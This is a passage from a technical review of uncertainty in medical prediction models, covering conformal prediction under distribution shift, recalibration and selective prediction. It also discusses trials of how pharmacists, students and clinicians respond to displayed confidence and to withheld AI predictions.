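Others, including the statisticians Gerds and Kattan, argue against presenting intervals. One argument is that a calibrated risk already contains everything a decision needs. Suppose an untreated cancer does harm $L$ and an operation does harm $C$ but prevents $L$. If the patient's risk $p$ is uncertain, the expected harm of not operating is

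$$E[pL]=L\,E[p].$$

The doctor should operate if the average risk $E[p]$ is above $C/L$, however widely the possible risks vary. If that threshold is 10%, both patients with a 20% risk should have the operation, regardless of how wide their intervals are.

Riley and colleagues reply, in part, that most models don't report this average over all plausible versions of the model, but a single risk from one fitted equation, which can differ from it. In their example, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the bootstrap models is 4.7%, so he should not have the biopsy. This is a good reason to take uncertainty into account when calculating the risk, but not to display it, since 4.7% alone would have been enough for his decision.

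A stronger reply is that doctors can also seek more information. Suppose that for people like the patient with the wide interval, the real risk is either 3%, with a probability of 70%, or 60%, with a probability of 30%. The average is about 20%, so operating is the best choice for now. But a model built on more data would probably show that the operation is unnecessary. For the patient with the narrow interval, it would almost certainly support the same decision. (The interval doesn't show whether another test would help, because a biopsy could settle the diagnosis for either patient.)

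Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model's benefit across a population is enough to justify using it, even if another equally useful model would recommend the opposite for some patients. But they want doctors to consider this uncertainty when discussing treatment with a patient.

Both sides of this debate usually assume that new patients come from the same population as the training data. If a shift has doubled the risk for everyone with these inputs, the 20% estimate is wrong for both patients. A bootstrap interval calculated from the old data would still be 15% to 26% for one of them, and would not contain the real risk of 40%.

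## Prediction sets with a stated coverage rate

Unlike the methods in the previous section, conformal prediction can guarantee how often it will be right. It replaces a single diagnosis with a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one at a rate chosen in advance, such as 90%, called the coverage. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration patients and the new patient could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. A distribution shift usually violates this assumption.

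### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model sorts retinal photographs into five grades of diabetic retinopathy: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. The hospital has 99 photographs with known grades that the developers didn't use for training. To get 90% coverage, a program does this:

1. For each of the 99 photographs, take the probability that the model gave to the true grade and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the model thought the true grade unlikely.
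2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score of every grade, and include each grade whose score is at most 0.70. In other words, include every grade with a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives a new photograph 2% for none, 8% for mild, 45% for moderate, 38% for severe and 7% for proliferative, the set contains moderate and severe, the two grades that reach 30%. If it gives 95% for none, the set contains only that grade. If no grade reaches 30%, the set is empty, although many versions of the method then add the most probable grade.

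With $n$ calibration patients and an accepted error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. With fewer than nine patients, a 90% target gives a rank higher than $n$, so the set has to include every grade.

The proof is short. Put the 99 calibration scores together with the score of the new patient's true grade. If all 100 are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties). The set contains the true grade exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, so

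$$P(\text{set contains the true grade})=P(\text{rank}\le 90)=\frac{90}{100}.$$

Nothing in this argument requires the model to be accurate or its probabilities to be calibrated. A poor model just produces larger sets.

### Coverage on average and in groups

The 90% guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With a single calibration sample of 99 patients, coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 patients by about 1 point.

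More importantly, the coverage rate is an average over new patients, so it can hide poor coverage among those who die. If 10% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone has 90% coverage and misses every death. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports a result close to this for one of its models, which predicted death in intensive care. The model had 89.5% coverage overall, but its prediction sets included death for only 16.1% of the patients who died.

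Coverage for deaths also depended on the scale of the predicted risks. Multiplying every patient's odds by 4 before calibration raised it to 59.3%, and dividing them by 4 lowered it to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed at about 89.5%, and the ranking of patients didn't change. Correcting a model for a new prevalence also multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so a hospital that does this could change which patients the sets cover without seeing any change in overall coverage.

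Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give a similar example with patient groups. If 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, 92% coverage for white patients and 62% for black patients average out to about 90%. In their experiment on seven kinds of skin lesion, overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

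### Coverage at new sites

*Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* (Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi, 2026) trained and calibrated models on photographs from one Indian eye hospital, then tested them on 455 photographs from another Indian clinic with a different camera. It compared four scores. The simple score is the one in the example above. The cumulative score adds up the probabilities from the most likely grade down to the true one, with or without a penalty for large sets. The ordinal score allows only sets of neighbouring grades. The table gives one network's results with a 90% target.

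| Score | Coverage, original hospital | Coverage, new clinic | Severe disease, new clinic | Average grades per set, new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90.5% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 1.39 |
| Cumulative | 92.8% | 71.0% | 43.1% | 1.65 |
| Cumulative with penalty | 91.7% | 66.9% | 33.3% | 1.48 |
| Ordinal | 94.0% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 1.87 |

Severe disease made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of those from the new clinic, so a weakness on severe cases that hardly affected average coverage at the first hospital lowered it more at the clinic. But this change in prevalence doesn't explain the whole drop, because coverage of the other four grades together was still only about 74% with the simple score. A different network's coverage fell by a similar amount on a third dataset, from 92% to 63% with the cumulative score.

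*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports a more extreme result. Five models for chronic kidney disease, trained on 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, perfectly ranked test patients from the same dataset. On 97 patients from Boston, coverage fell to between 21% and 25%, against a target of 90%. The logistic regression's prediction sets each contained one label, which was correct for 23.7% of the Boston patients. Exactly that share had kidney disease, so the model probably labelled everyone as having it.

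This was closer to a stress test than to normal use. Seven of the 24 inputs didn't exist in the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore, and the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58. The study shows that the guarantee means little when exchangeability fails completely, but it is weak evidence of what a hospital should expect from a model whose inputs it records.

A model can rank cases well on new data and still fall short of its target coverage. Yasar, Yagin and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, trained models on 140 pancreatic tumours to tell two subtypes apart, and tested them on 150 tumours from another cohort. The AUROC was above 0.9, but prediction sets meant to include the true subtype 95% of the time did so only about 85% of the time. Some of the misses may come from the labels, because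 two accepted ways of assigning the subtype agreed on only 71% of the new tumours.

Coverage is hard to judge without the size of the prediction sets, because a model that barely separates the outcomes can still reach its target. Shukla, Tib and Garg (2026), in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift*, predicted death from sepsis using gene activity in the blood of 936 patients from four cohorts, and tested each model on a cohort it hadn't seen. With a 90% target, logistic regression on 7,660 separate genes had 56% coverage, while logistic regression on 50 summary scores, each combining many genes, had 91%. But the second model had an AUROC of only 0.56, little better than chance, so it presumably reached the target by often including both outcomes in its sets.

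### Weighting the calibration patients

Pure covariate shift has a proven correction, which weights each calibration patient by how much more common such patients are at the new hospital. Ulichney and Coston used the same ratio to estimate a model's error there. The threshold becomes the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, instead of 90% of the patients. The total includes the new patient's own weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes this weighting as the standard tool. In the simulations of *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026), where only the distribution of the inputs changed, weighting restored average coverage.

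The first cost is precision. According to *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), weighted patients behave roughly like a smaller number of unweighted ones, namely

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose 10 of 100 calibration patients are over 70, but 90% of patients at the new hospital are. Each older patient then gets a weight of 9 and each younger one a weight of 0.11, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 to about 12. The effective sample size does not fully determine how much coverage varies. In the paper's examples, the variance of coverage differed about twofold between shifts with the same effective sample size, depending on whether the heavily weighted patients had high or low scores.

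A hospital also has to estimate the weights, since nobody knows the true ratio. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) explains that errors in the estimated ratio can reduce coverage, and that the estimates are worst for patients who are common at the new site but rare or absent in the calibration data. The correction matters most for these patients. The paper proposes capping the ratio, which makes the threshold more stable.

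Weighting can't correct a concept shift, because it assumes that the same inputs still imply the same risk. When Yasar and colleagues tried it on the pancreatic tumours, coverage was 84.7% with or without weighting.

For a pure prevalence shift, the weights depend on the diagnosis instead of the inputs. If the hospital knows the new mix of diagnoses, for example from past records, Mehrtens and colleagues recommend resampling or weighting the calibration cases to match it.

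### Separate thresholds for groups

Calibrating each group separately gives each group its own coverage guarantee, as long as its calibration patients and new patients are exchangeable. If the groups are the diagnoses, these guarantees still hold under a pure prevalence shift, because it changes only the size of each group.

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) set separate thresholds for benign and cancerous prostate biopsies. They tested the prediction sets on 794 biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data, with a target coverage of 99.9%. The sets missed the true answer once, while the same model without sets made 14 errors. For 22% of the biopsies, the set contained both answers, so those biopsies would go to a pathologist.

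Rare groups make this difficult. Hasan and colleagues calibrated on 366 images, which would include only about 19 cases of severe retinopathy if it was as rare there as in their training data. A threshold based on 19 cases typically misses its target coverage by 6 or 7 percentage points, even without distribution shift.

You and colleagues used 106,488 intensive-care records from 82 American hospitals. They grouped patients by whether a particular measurement was on record, choosing the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals, and set a separate threshold for each group. They counted the method as successful if it reduced the gap between actual coverage and 90% in whichever group was further off.

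| Model | Reduction in gap, all test hospitals pooled | Reduction in gap, average within each hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.3 points | −0.2 points |
| Neural network | 1.2 points | 0.04 points |

Most of the gain disappeared when coverage was measured within each hospital. For logistic regression and the neural network, this is mainly because pooling lets errors at different hospitals cancel out. Suppose patients without the measurement have 95% coverage at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size. The pooled coverage is 90% and the gap is zero, although each hospital is off by 5 points. A method that gives 93% at both hospitals has a pooled gap of 3 points, but it is off by only 3 points at each hospital instead of 5.

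The gradient-boosted trees got slightly worse for a different reason. Pooling gives most weight to the hospitals where a group is large. If one hospital has 900 patients without the measurement and covers 90% of them, while another has 100 and covers 70%, the pooled figure is 88%. A doctor at the second hospital still works with 70%. (The reversal itself was small enough to be chance.)

Grouping patients by predicted risk worked better than grouping them by the missing measurement in five of the study's six comparisons, although it does not guarantee coverage for patients with missing data. Grouping by both risk and outcome raised the coverage of deaths from 16.1% to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then got a prediction set containing both outcomes, which gives a doctor no information about which one to expect.

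### Sets of neighbouring grades

On an ordered scale, an ordinary prediction set can skip a grade, for example by including mild and severe but not moderate. With a 95% coverage target, the sets built from Hasan and colleagues' cumulative score skipped a grade for 16% to 22% of the photographs from the new clinic, depending on the network. Their ordinal method starts with the most probable grade and repeatedly adds the more probable neighbour, so its sets never skip a grade.

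The method more than halved the coverage shortfall for severe disease. It helps there because severe disease lies between two other grades, so a run of neighbouring grades often includes it. For proliferative disease, at the end of the scale, coverage was slightly lower than with the cumulative score (68.8% against 70.6%).

The overall gain seems to come mainly from larger sets. Raising the target of the simple score from 90% to 95% gave sets of about the same size as the ordinal ones (1.93 grades against 1.87) and slightly higher coverage at the new clinic (78.9% against 76.6%). The best result for severe disease was 94.5%, with another network and a 95% target, but those sets contained three of the five grades on average. A doctor may still prefer sets of neighbouring grades because they are easier to act on.

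### Updating after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the threshold as outcomes arrive. If $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 when the latest set missed the true answer and 0 when it didn't, the error rate used for the next patient is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.01$, every miss lowers the error rate used to build the next set by 0.009, which makes that set larger, while every success raises the rate by 0.001. These changes cancel out when nine sets in ten contain the truth. The method needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

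The method needs outcomes soon after each prediction, and it restores only average coverage, by enlarging the sets. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested it on supply-chain data from before and during the pandemic. Coverage recovered under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative.

### Recalibrating on local cases

The most dependable way to restore coverage is to recalibrate with labelled cases from the new hospital. The model stays the same, and the guarantee applies again because the calibration cases now come from that hospital's population. Mehrtens and colleagues used 1,000 local images to restore coverage on lymph-node slides from two new hospitals. Shukla and colleagues got close to their target coverage when they calibrated on patients from the cohort they were testing.

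With Yasar's tumours, calibrating on a small part of the new cohort raised coverage to 98%, above the 95% target. A larger calibration sample from the original cohort hadn't reached the target, so the problem was the source of the cases rather than their number. But after recalibration, the sets no longer gave a single answer for about 61% of tumours. With an 80% target, coverage was 89% and only 7% of tumours needed referral. Recalibration can't add information the model lacks, so it often turns wrong answers into referrals.

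Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recalibrated a blood-cell classifier on 1,000 images from an outside dataset and got 90.2% coverage on another 1,000, with a 90% target. The old threshold already gave 89.8% on the outside images, so recalibration had little to correct. At all three targets the researchers tried, coverage equals the share of prediction sets that weren't empty, which would mean that every non-empty set contained the correct label. That would be surprising for a classifier that mislabelled 6% of these images.

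Mehrtens and colleagues point out that hospitals with 1,000 labelled images could also use them to improve the model. The new coverage guarantee holds only until the distribution shifts again.

### Lost coverage and larger sets as warnings

A hospital can treat a fall in coverage below the stated rate as a warning. If coverage falls from 90% to 66%, as it did for diabetic retinopathy, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 14 patients with known diagnoses to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall to 85% takes about 250 patients. Every labelled patient counts towards this test, so it needs far fewer patients than a check on sensitivity. But because the test pools all diagnoses, it can miss a failure that affects only a rare one.

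Olsson and colleagues tested this idea by comparing predictions for new biopsies with those in the calibration set. They estimated that 49 biopsies were enough to detect a new scanner, and 10 or 12 to detect a different laboratory and scanner. Error rates in these new settings were higher than stated, so the alarms reflected a real loss of reliability. At the laboratory where detection took 12 biopsies, however, different pathologists had also assigned the grades, which could explain some of the difference.

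The size of the sets can be measured immediately, without waiting for diagnoses. *The dashboard says “perfect”* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on computer networks, found that coverage fell far below its 90% target on data from another year. At the same time, the share of cases that didn't get exactly one answer rose from about 10% to between 42% and 85% for the main model, so anyone monitoring that share would have noticed the problem.

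The kidney models show that set size does not always reveal a drop in coverage. For the logistic regression, the share of patients with a single answer rose from 93% in the Indian data to 100% in Boston, while coverage fell from 80% to 24%. A hospital that monitored only set size would have thought the model had become more certain. The gradient-boosted trees did give a warning on the same patients, because more than half of their sets were empty.

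Standard shift detectors don't predict the loss of coverage well. In Lee's supply-chain study, the coverage of eight models fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points during the same pandemic. Two detectors, maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier trained to separate old cases from new ones, detected a shift for all eight, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. Models that relied heavily on a single input tended to lose the most coverage. If this also holds for clinical models, a hospital could check for such reliance before using a model.

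### Single answers that are wrong

A set with one diagnosis looks like a confident answer, and some researchers have used conformal prediction to select the cases a model can handle alone. Mehrtens and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because the guarantee covers all the sets together and not the sets of any particular size. With two possible answers, both of these outcomes have 90% coverage:

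| | One answer, correct | Both answers | One answer, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Model B | 0% | 90% | 10% |

A single answer is right eight times out of nine with model A and always wrong with model B. Real models are rarely as bad as model B, and in the skin-lesion experiment single answers were right more often than the target required. But this happened because the network's own probabilities were informative, and the conformal method did not ensure it.

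Sets are also less useful when there are few possible answers. Mehrtens and colleagues reduced the seven skin conditions to two labels, benign and malignant, and at high coverage targets most sets contained both.

A hospital that wants to rely on a model's confident answers can set a different target, such as 95% accuracy among the predictions that exceed a confidence threshold $\lambda$:

$$P(\text{prediction correct}\mid \text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ge 0.95.$$

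Labelled cases can be used to choose a threshold $\lambda$ that, with high probability, controls the error rate of the predictions doctors would see. This makes it a better basis for withholding the rest. The error control still depends on the labelled cases resembling the new ones, so a threshold chosen before a scanner change may let through many more wrong answers afterwards.

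## What clinicians do with displayed confidence and withheld predictions

When a prediction is doubtful, the software can show the doubt as a percentage, a range or a set of possible answers, and leave clinicians to decide how much weight the prediction deserves. It can also hide the prediction, so that clinicians decide the case without it. Both approaches are meant to reduce automation bias, so that clinicians reject more of the software's wrong advice.

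Even well-calibrated confidence scores are useless if clinicians ignore or misread them, so researchers have tested how people respond to displayed confidence and to withheld predictions. The main trials used written cases or photographs, and participants' decisions did not affect real patients.

### A histogram for pharmacists

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (2025), Lester, Rowell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of a filled pill bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with advice from a neural network. Half saw only a list of ticks for whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a histogram of the network's probabilities from 50 runs with Monte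 Carlo dropout.

The network normally identifies 98.5% of pills correctly. The researchers chose a set of images on which its accuracy was 79%, because otherwise the pharmacists would have seen hardly any mistakes.

| Bottle and advice | Number of bottles | Correct decisions without AI | With plain advice | With histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, advice to reject | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
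| Right drug, advice to accept | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong drug, advice to accept | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, advice to reject | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of automation bias. Pharmacists accepted 94.6% of correctly filled bottles when working alone, but only 81.2% when given plain advice to reject them. With the histogram, the drop was about a third smaller.

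The third row covers only two bottles and 15 pharmacists per group. The histogram group got 25 of 30 decisions right and the other group got 23. Lester and colleagues put more weight on this row and conclude that the histogram protects against approving the wrong drug, but their evidence is a difference of two decisions.

Over all 100 bottles, pharmacists with plain advice did slightly better (94.2% correct against 93.1%), because those with the histogram rejected more good bottles that the network had correctly approved. In a real pharmacy, nearly all bottles are good ones that the network correctly approves. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 bottles contain the wrong drug and the advice is always right. At the rates in the first two rows, pharmacists with the histogram would needlessly reject about 58 good bottles, compared with 8 for those with plain advice, and would catch roughly 0.6 more of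 the bad ones. That is about 80 extra double-checks for each extra error caught. A pharmacy may well accept the extra checks, since each takes little effort and the wrong drug can kill.

Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more cautious and therefore more willing to reject any bottle. This fits the first three rows but not the last, where the histogram group rejected fewer bottles. Some pharmacists in that group may have seen from the spread of probabilities that the advice was unreliable. The histogram group was also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per bottle, but the pharmacists in the other group were seven years older on average, which may explain part of the difference.

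### Percentages and explanations

A larger experiment separated the effect of percentages from the effect of an explanation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 students in their clinical years at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each student answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe by dividing 100 points among the drugs, first alone and then after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. GPT-4o chose the right drug 73.4% of the time, while the students alone were right 61.7% of the time on similar questions.

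Some students saw one recommended drug, while others saw the model's top two drugs with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Half of each group also got a written explanation. The table shows the average points students gave the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Advice | When the advice was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Two drugs with percentages | 85.7 | 18.2 | 67.7 |
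| One drug, with explanation | 95.6 | 7.3 | 72.1 |
| Two drugs with percentages, with explanation | 91.7 | 11.6 | 70.4 |

Without an explanation, percentages weakened the influence of both right and wrong advice, and the two effects cancelled out. Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think the model was to change their answers as much as the real students did. For students who saw one drug, the figure was 90% when the advice was right and 80% when it was wrong. For those who saw percentages, it was 78% and 72%, close to the model's real accuracy.

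So percentages brought trust to about the right level, but the overall score didn't improve. One reason is that the score rewards blind trust in any adviser that is better than the student. A student who always gave all 100 points to the model's first choice would have averaged 73.4, more than any of the four groups. A measure that penalised confident mistakes might have favoured the percentages.

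Khanna and colleagues stress a different result, that explanations did more harm when they accompanied percentages. When the advice was wrong, an explanation lowered performance by 6.6 points with percentages and 3.1 without. The 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be chance. Students who saw percentages and an explanation still did better on wrong advice than those who saw a single drug with an explanation, though some of that advantage may come from the second drug, which was presumably sometimes the right one. The data do support the conclusion that a fluent explanation removed most of the caution that the percentages had created.

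In the experiment, wrong advice also swayed students who had initially favoured the right drug. Afterwards they gave that drug only 35.7 points on average, and 21.3 if the advice came with an explanation.

Khanna and colleagues calculate that a system would do more good if it gave explanations only when its confidence was high, or only to less competent users. Nobody has tested either policy on their students, and the first depends on the model's confidence being reliable.

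### Survival estimates that changed no decisions

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American oncologists three descriptions of patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how many months each patient would live. They also decided whether to refer the patient to palliative care, which treats symptoms and supports people with serious illness, and whether to discuss the patient's wishes for future treatment. They answered again after reading a sentence from a hypothetical algorithm. The sentence gave a survival range, such as 18 to 24 months, compared the patient's outlook with that of the doctor's other patients, or did both.

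An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a benchmark based on a published prognostic index. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. It was 82.3% with a range, 88.2% with both kinds of information, and only 56.8% with the comparison alone.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had centred each range on the same benchmark they used for scoring, so any oncologist who repeated a number from the range was bound to count as accurate. The trial shows that oncologists will adopt an algorithm's figure, but not whether they would notice a bad one. No group saw a single number instead of a range, so the trial also doesn't show whether expressing the uncertainty made any difference.

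The oncologists changed only two of 153 decisions about discussing future treatment and one of 153 about palliative care. This is partly because guidelines recommend both steps for all three patients, and nearly every oncologist had already chosen them for the sickest patient. Only 43% had recommended palliative care for the patient with the best outlook, so many could still have changed their decision, but learning that a patient may live for three years is no reason to refer them sooner.

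Parikh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have stuck to their first decision, or that the new estimates didn't cross the threshold at which they would act differently. The second explanation would apply to displayed confidence too, since an interval wholly above a doctor's treatment threshold wouldn't change the decision to treat.

### Prediction sets on altered photographs

The evidence on prediction sets comes mainly from people outside medicine. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, paid 600 American adults, recruited through Prolific, to label 16 everyday photographs each from 1,000 possible labels. Four photographs were ordinary, and 12 had strong blur, snow or frost added, which is a covariate shift. One group worked without AI. The others saw either a network's top answer with its probability,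 its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set with 95% target coverage.

On easy altered photographs, the sets did worst, with 79.5% of labels correct, compared with 89.6% for the top answer and 85.7% for the top ten. The results were very different on hard altered photographs.

| Display | Hard altered photographs with smaller sets (30 labels on average) | Hard altered photographs with larger sets (91 labels on average) |
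|---|---|---|
| No AI | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Top ten answers | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

A photograph counted as hard if the network gave its true label a low probability, so the network's top answer was almost always wrong. People who saw that answer did worse than people who saw nothing, even though the network's probability was printed beside it. People did better with prediction sets than with the other two displays, but with the larger sets they did no better than without AI, and Zhang and colleagues suggest withholding predictions for such images.

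The sets could help only because they still contained the true label for 90% of these photographs. The coverage guarantee no longer applied, but coverage stayed high because the network's probabilities became so spread out that the sets grew to dozens of labels. Even when a set contained the true label, people often failed to pick it. There were only 20 hard altered photographs, so a different selection could have changed the ranking of the displays.

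*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. Since coverage was the same, the benefit presumably came from the varying size of the conformal sets, which are short for easy cases and signal doubt about hard ones.

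Some systems go further and make people choose from the prediction set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which this restriction improved accuracy when the model was well calibrated. The restriction would be dangerous after a distribution shift. If coverage has fallen to 66%, a doctor confined to the set can't choose the right diagnosis for about a third of patients.

### Selective prediction

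Selective prediction means showing a prediction only when some measure of reliability is high enough, and otherwise leaving the case to the clinician. If $u(X)$ is the model's confidence in its answer $\hat Y$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold, two quantities describe the rule, the share of cases answered $a$ and the error rate among them $e$:

$$a(\lambda)=P(u(X)\ge\lambda),\qquad e(\lambda)=P(\hat Y\ne Y\mid u(X)\ge\lambda).$$

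Raising the confidence threshold lowers the share of cases the model answers. It also lowers the error rate on those cases if low-confidence predictions are more often wrong. In an invented example with 1,000 X-rays, a model tested on familiar data makes 10 mistakes among the 500 images it is most confident about, 30 among the next 300, and 60 among the last 200. After a shift, its confidence is unchanged, but it makes 100, 75 and 60 mistakes in the same three groups.

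| X-rays the model answers | Error rate on familiar data | Error rate after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10% | 24% |
| The 800 with the highest confidence | 5% | 22% |
| The 500 with the highest confidence | 2% | 20% |

If a hospital chose the middle row for its 5% error rate, 22% of the predictions it displays would now be wrong. The software would still withhold one prediction in five, so nothing would look unusual. A stricter threshold would barely help, because confidence no longer separates right predictions from wrong ones.

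The errors that matter to patients are the clinicians' final ones. Their overall error rate is

$$E=a\,e_{\text{shown}}+(1-a)\,e_{\text{withheld}},$$

where $e_{\text{shown}}$ is how often clinicians are wrong when they see a prediction, and $e_{\text{withheld}}$ how often they are wrong when the software hides it. Withholding helps only if clinicians do better on those cases without the prediction than with it. Several simulation studies have assumed that $e_{\text{withheld}}$ is simply the error rate of clinicians who have no AI at all, but a doctor who knows that the software has declined to answer may behave differently.

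### Withheld predictions for 259 clinicians

*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. About 70% were senior physicians, and most of the rest were physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, including the chest X-ray and laboratory results. For each patient, they judged whether each of three conditions was a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians also chose treatments.

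Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the software replaced unreliable scores with the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to pass a check that they understood the message meant neither yes nor no.

The researchers classed 28 of the 135 predictions for the 45 patients as unreliable, and only about 10% of those 28 were right. The table covers just these 28 diagnoses.

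| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Condition absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Condition present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and withholding those predictions restored 8. For treatment, accuracy fell by 11 points, and withholding the predictions restored only 5.

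Clinicians also made different kinds of mistakes when the software withheld its prediction. For every 100 patients who had a condition, they missed 46, compared with 39 when they had no AI. For every 100 who didn't have it, they wrongly diagnosed 21, compared with 27 without AI. The 18% relative increase in missed diagnoses could be chance, but missed treatments rose by 35%, which was statistically significant. Overall accuracy looked almost normal because wrong diagnoses fell as missed ones rose. In respiratory failure, a missed pneumonia usually matters more than an unnecessary course of antibiotics, so patients could be worse off even with the same accuracy.

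Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians may have read "the model defers to you" as a hint that the condition was absent, despite the check. The diagnoses that still had scores may also have come to mind more easily than the one whose score was withheld. An earlier study of wildlife photographs couldn't have produced this effect, because its AI showed either its whole answer or nothing. Clinicians also rated cases with a withheld prediction as slightly harder, and Jabbour and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors make more mistakes when they deliberate slowly.

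Case order is another possible cause. The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the change, although it is hard to see why either would specifically make people miss conditions.

Clinicians with shorter training seemed more susceptible to wrong predictions. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 51%, while physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59%, but the trial was too small to test this difference. Parikh and colleagues cite a study of 140 radiologists in which the effect of AI varied from person to person but didn't depend on experience, so a hospital shouldn't assume that wrong predictions won't affect its senior staff.

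The AI was useful for the other 107 predictions, of which 91% were right. Without AI, clinicians diagnosed 80% of these cases correctly, compared with 85% when every score was shown and 86% with selective prediction. Weighted by the number of predictions in each set, overall accuracy was roughly 77% without AI, 79% with every score shown and 81% with selective prediction. Selective prediction did best, and showing every score was still slightly better than using no AI, though that advantage would not hold if a shift made a larger share of the predictions wrong.

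### The rule for choosing what to withhold

The 81% is close to a best case, because Jabbour and colleagues picked the 28 predictions by hand, knowing the correct diagnoses. They did this to study how clinicians react without also testing an algorithm. A hospital could not choose predictions this way, because it would need to know the diagnosis already.

The hand-picked rule withheld 21% of the predictions, and about 90% of those were wrong. In the Alzheimer's study from the section on estimating confidence, the most uncertain 30% of records contained about 61% of the errors. As a rough comparison, a rule that identified errors as well as in that study, applied to an AI with a 25% error rate, would withhold 30% of the predictions, and only about half of those would be wrong. Clinicians would lose the benefit of the correct ones and would get the "defers to you" message for more patients.

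Real rules for withholding predictions are also unlikely to affect all patients equally. The emergency-care model that Riley and colleagues mentioned made less certain predictions for Black patients, so a hospital that withheld uncertain predictions would withhold more of them for that group. For example, a rule that withholds 20% of predictions overall could withhold 15% in a group of 900 patients and 65% in a group of 100. If clinicians undertreat when a prediction is withheld, as they did in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the harm per patient would be greater in the smaller group. The trial compared types of clinician but not groups of patients, so the size of this effect is unknown.

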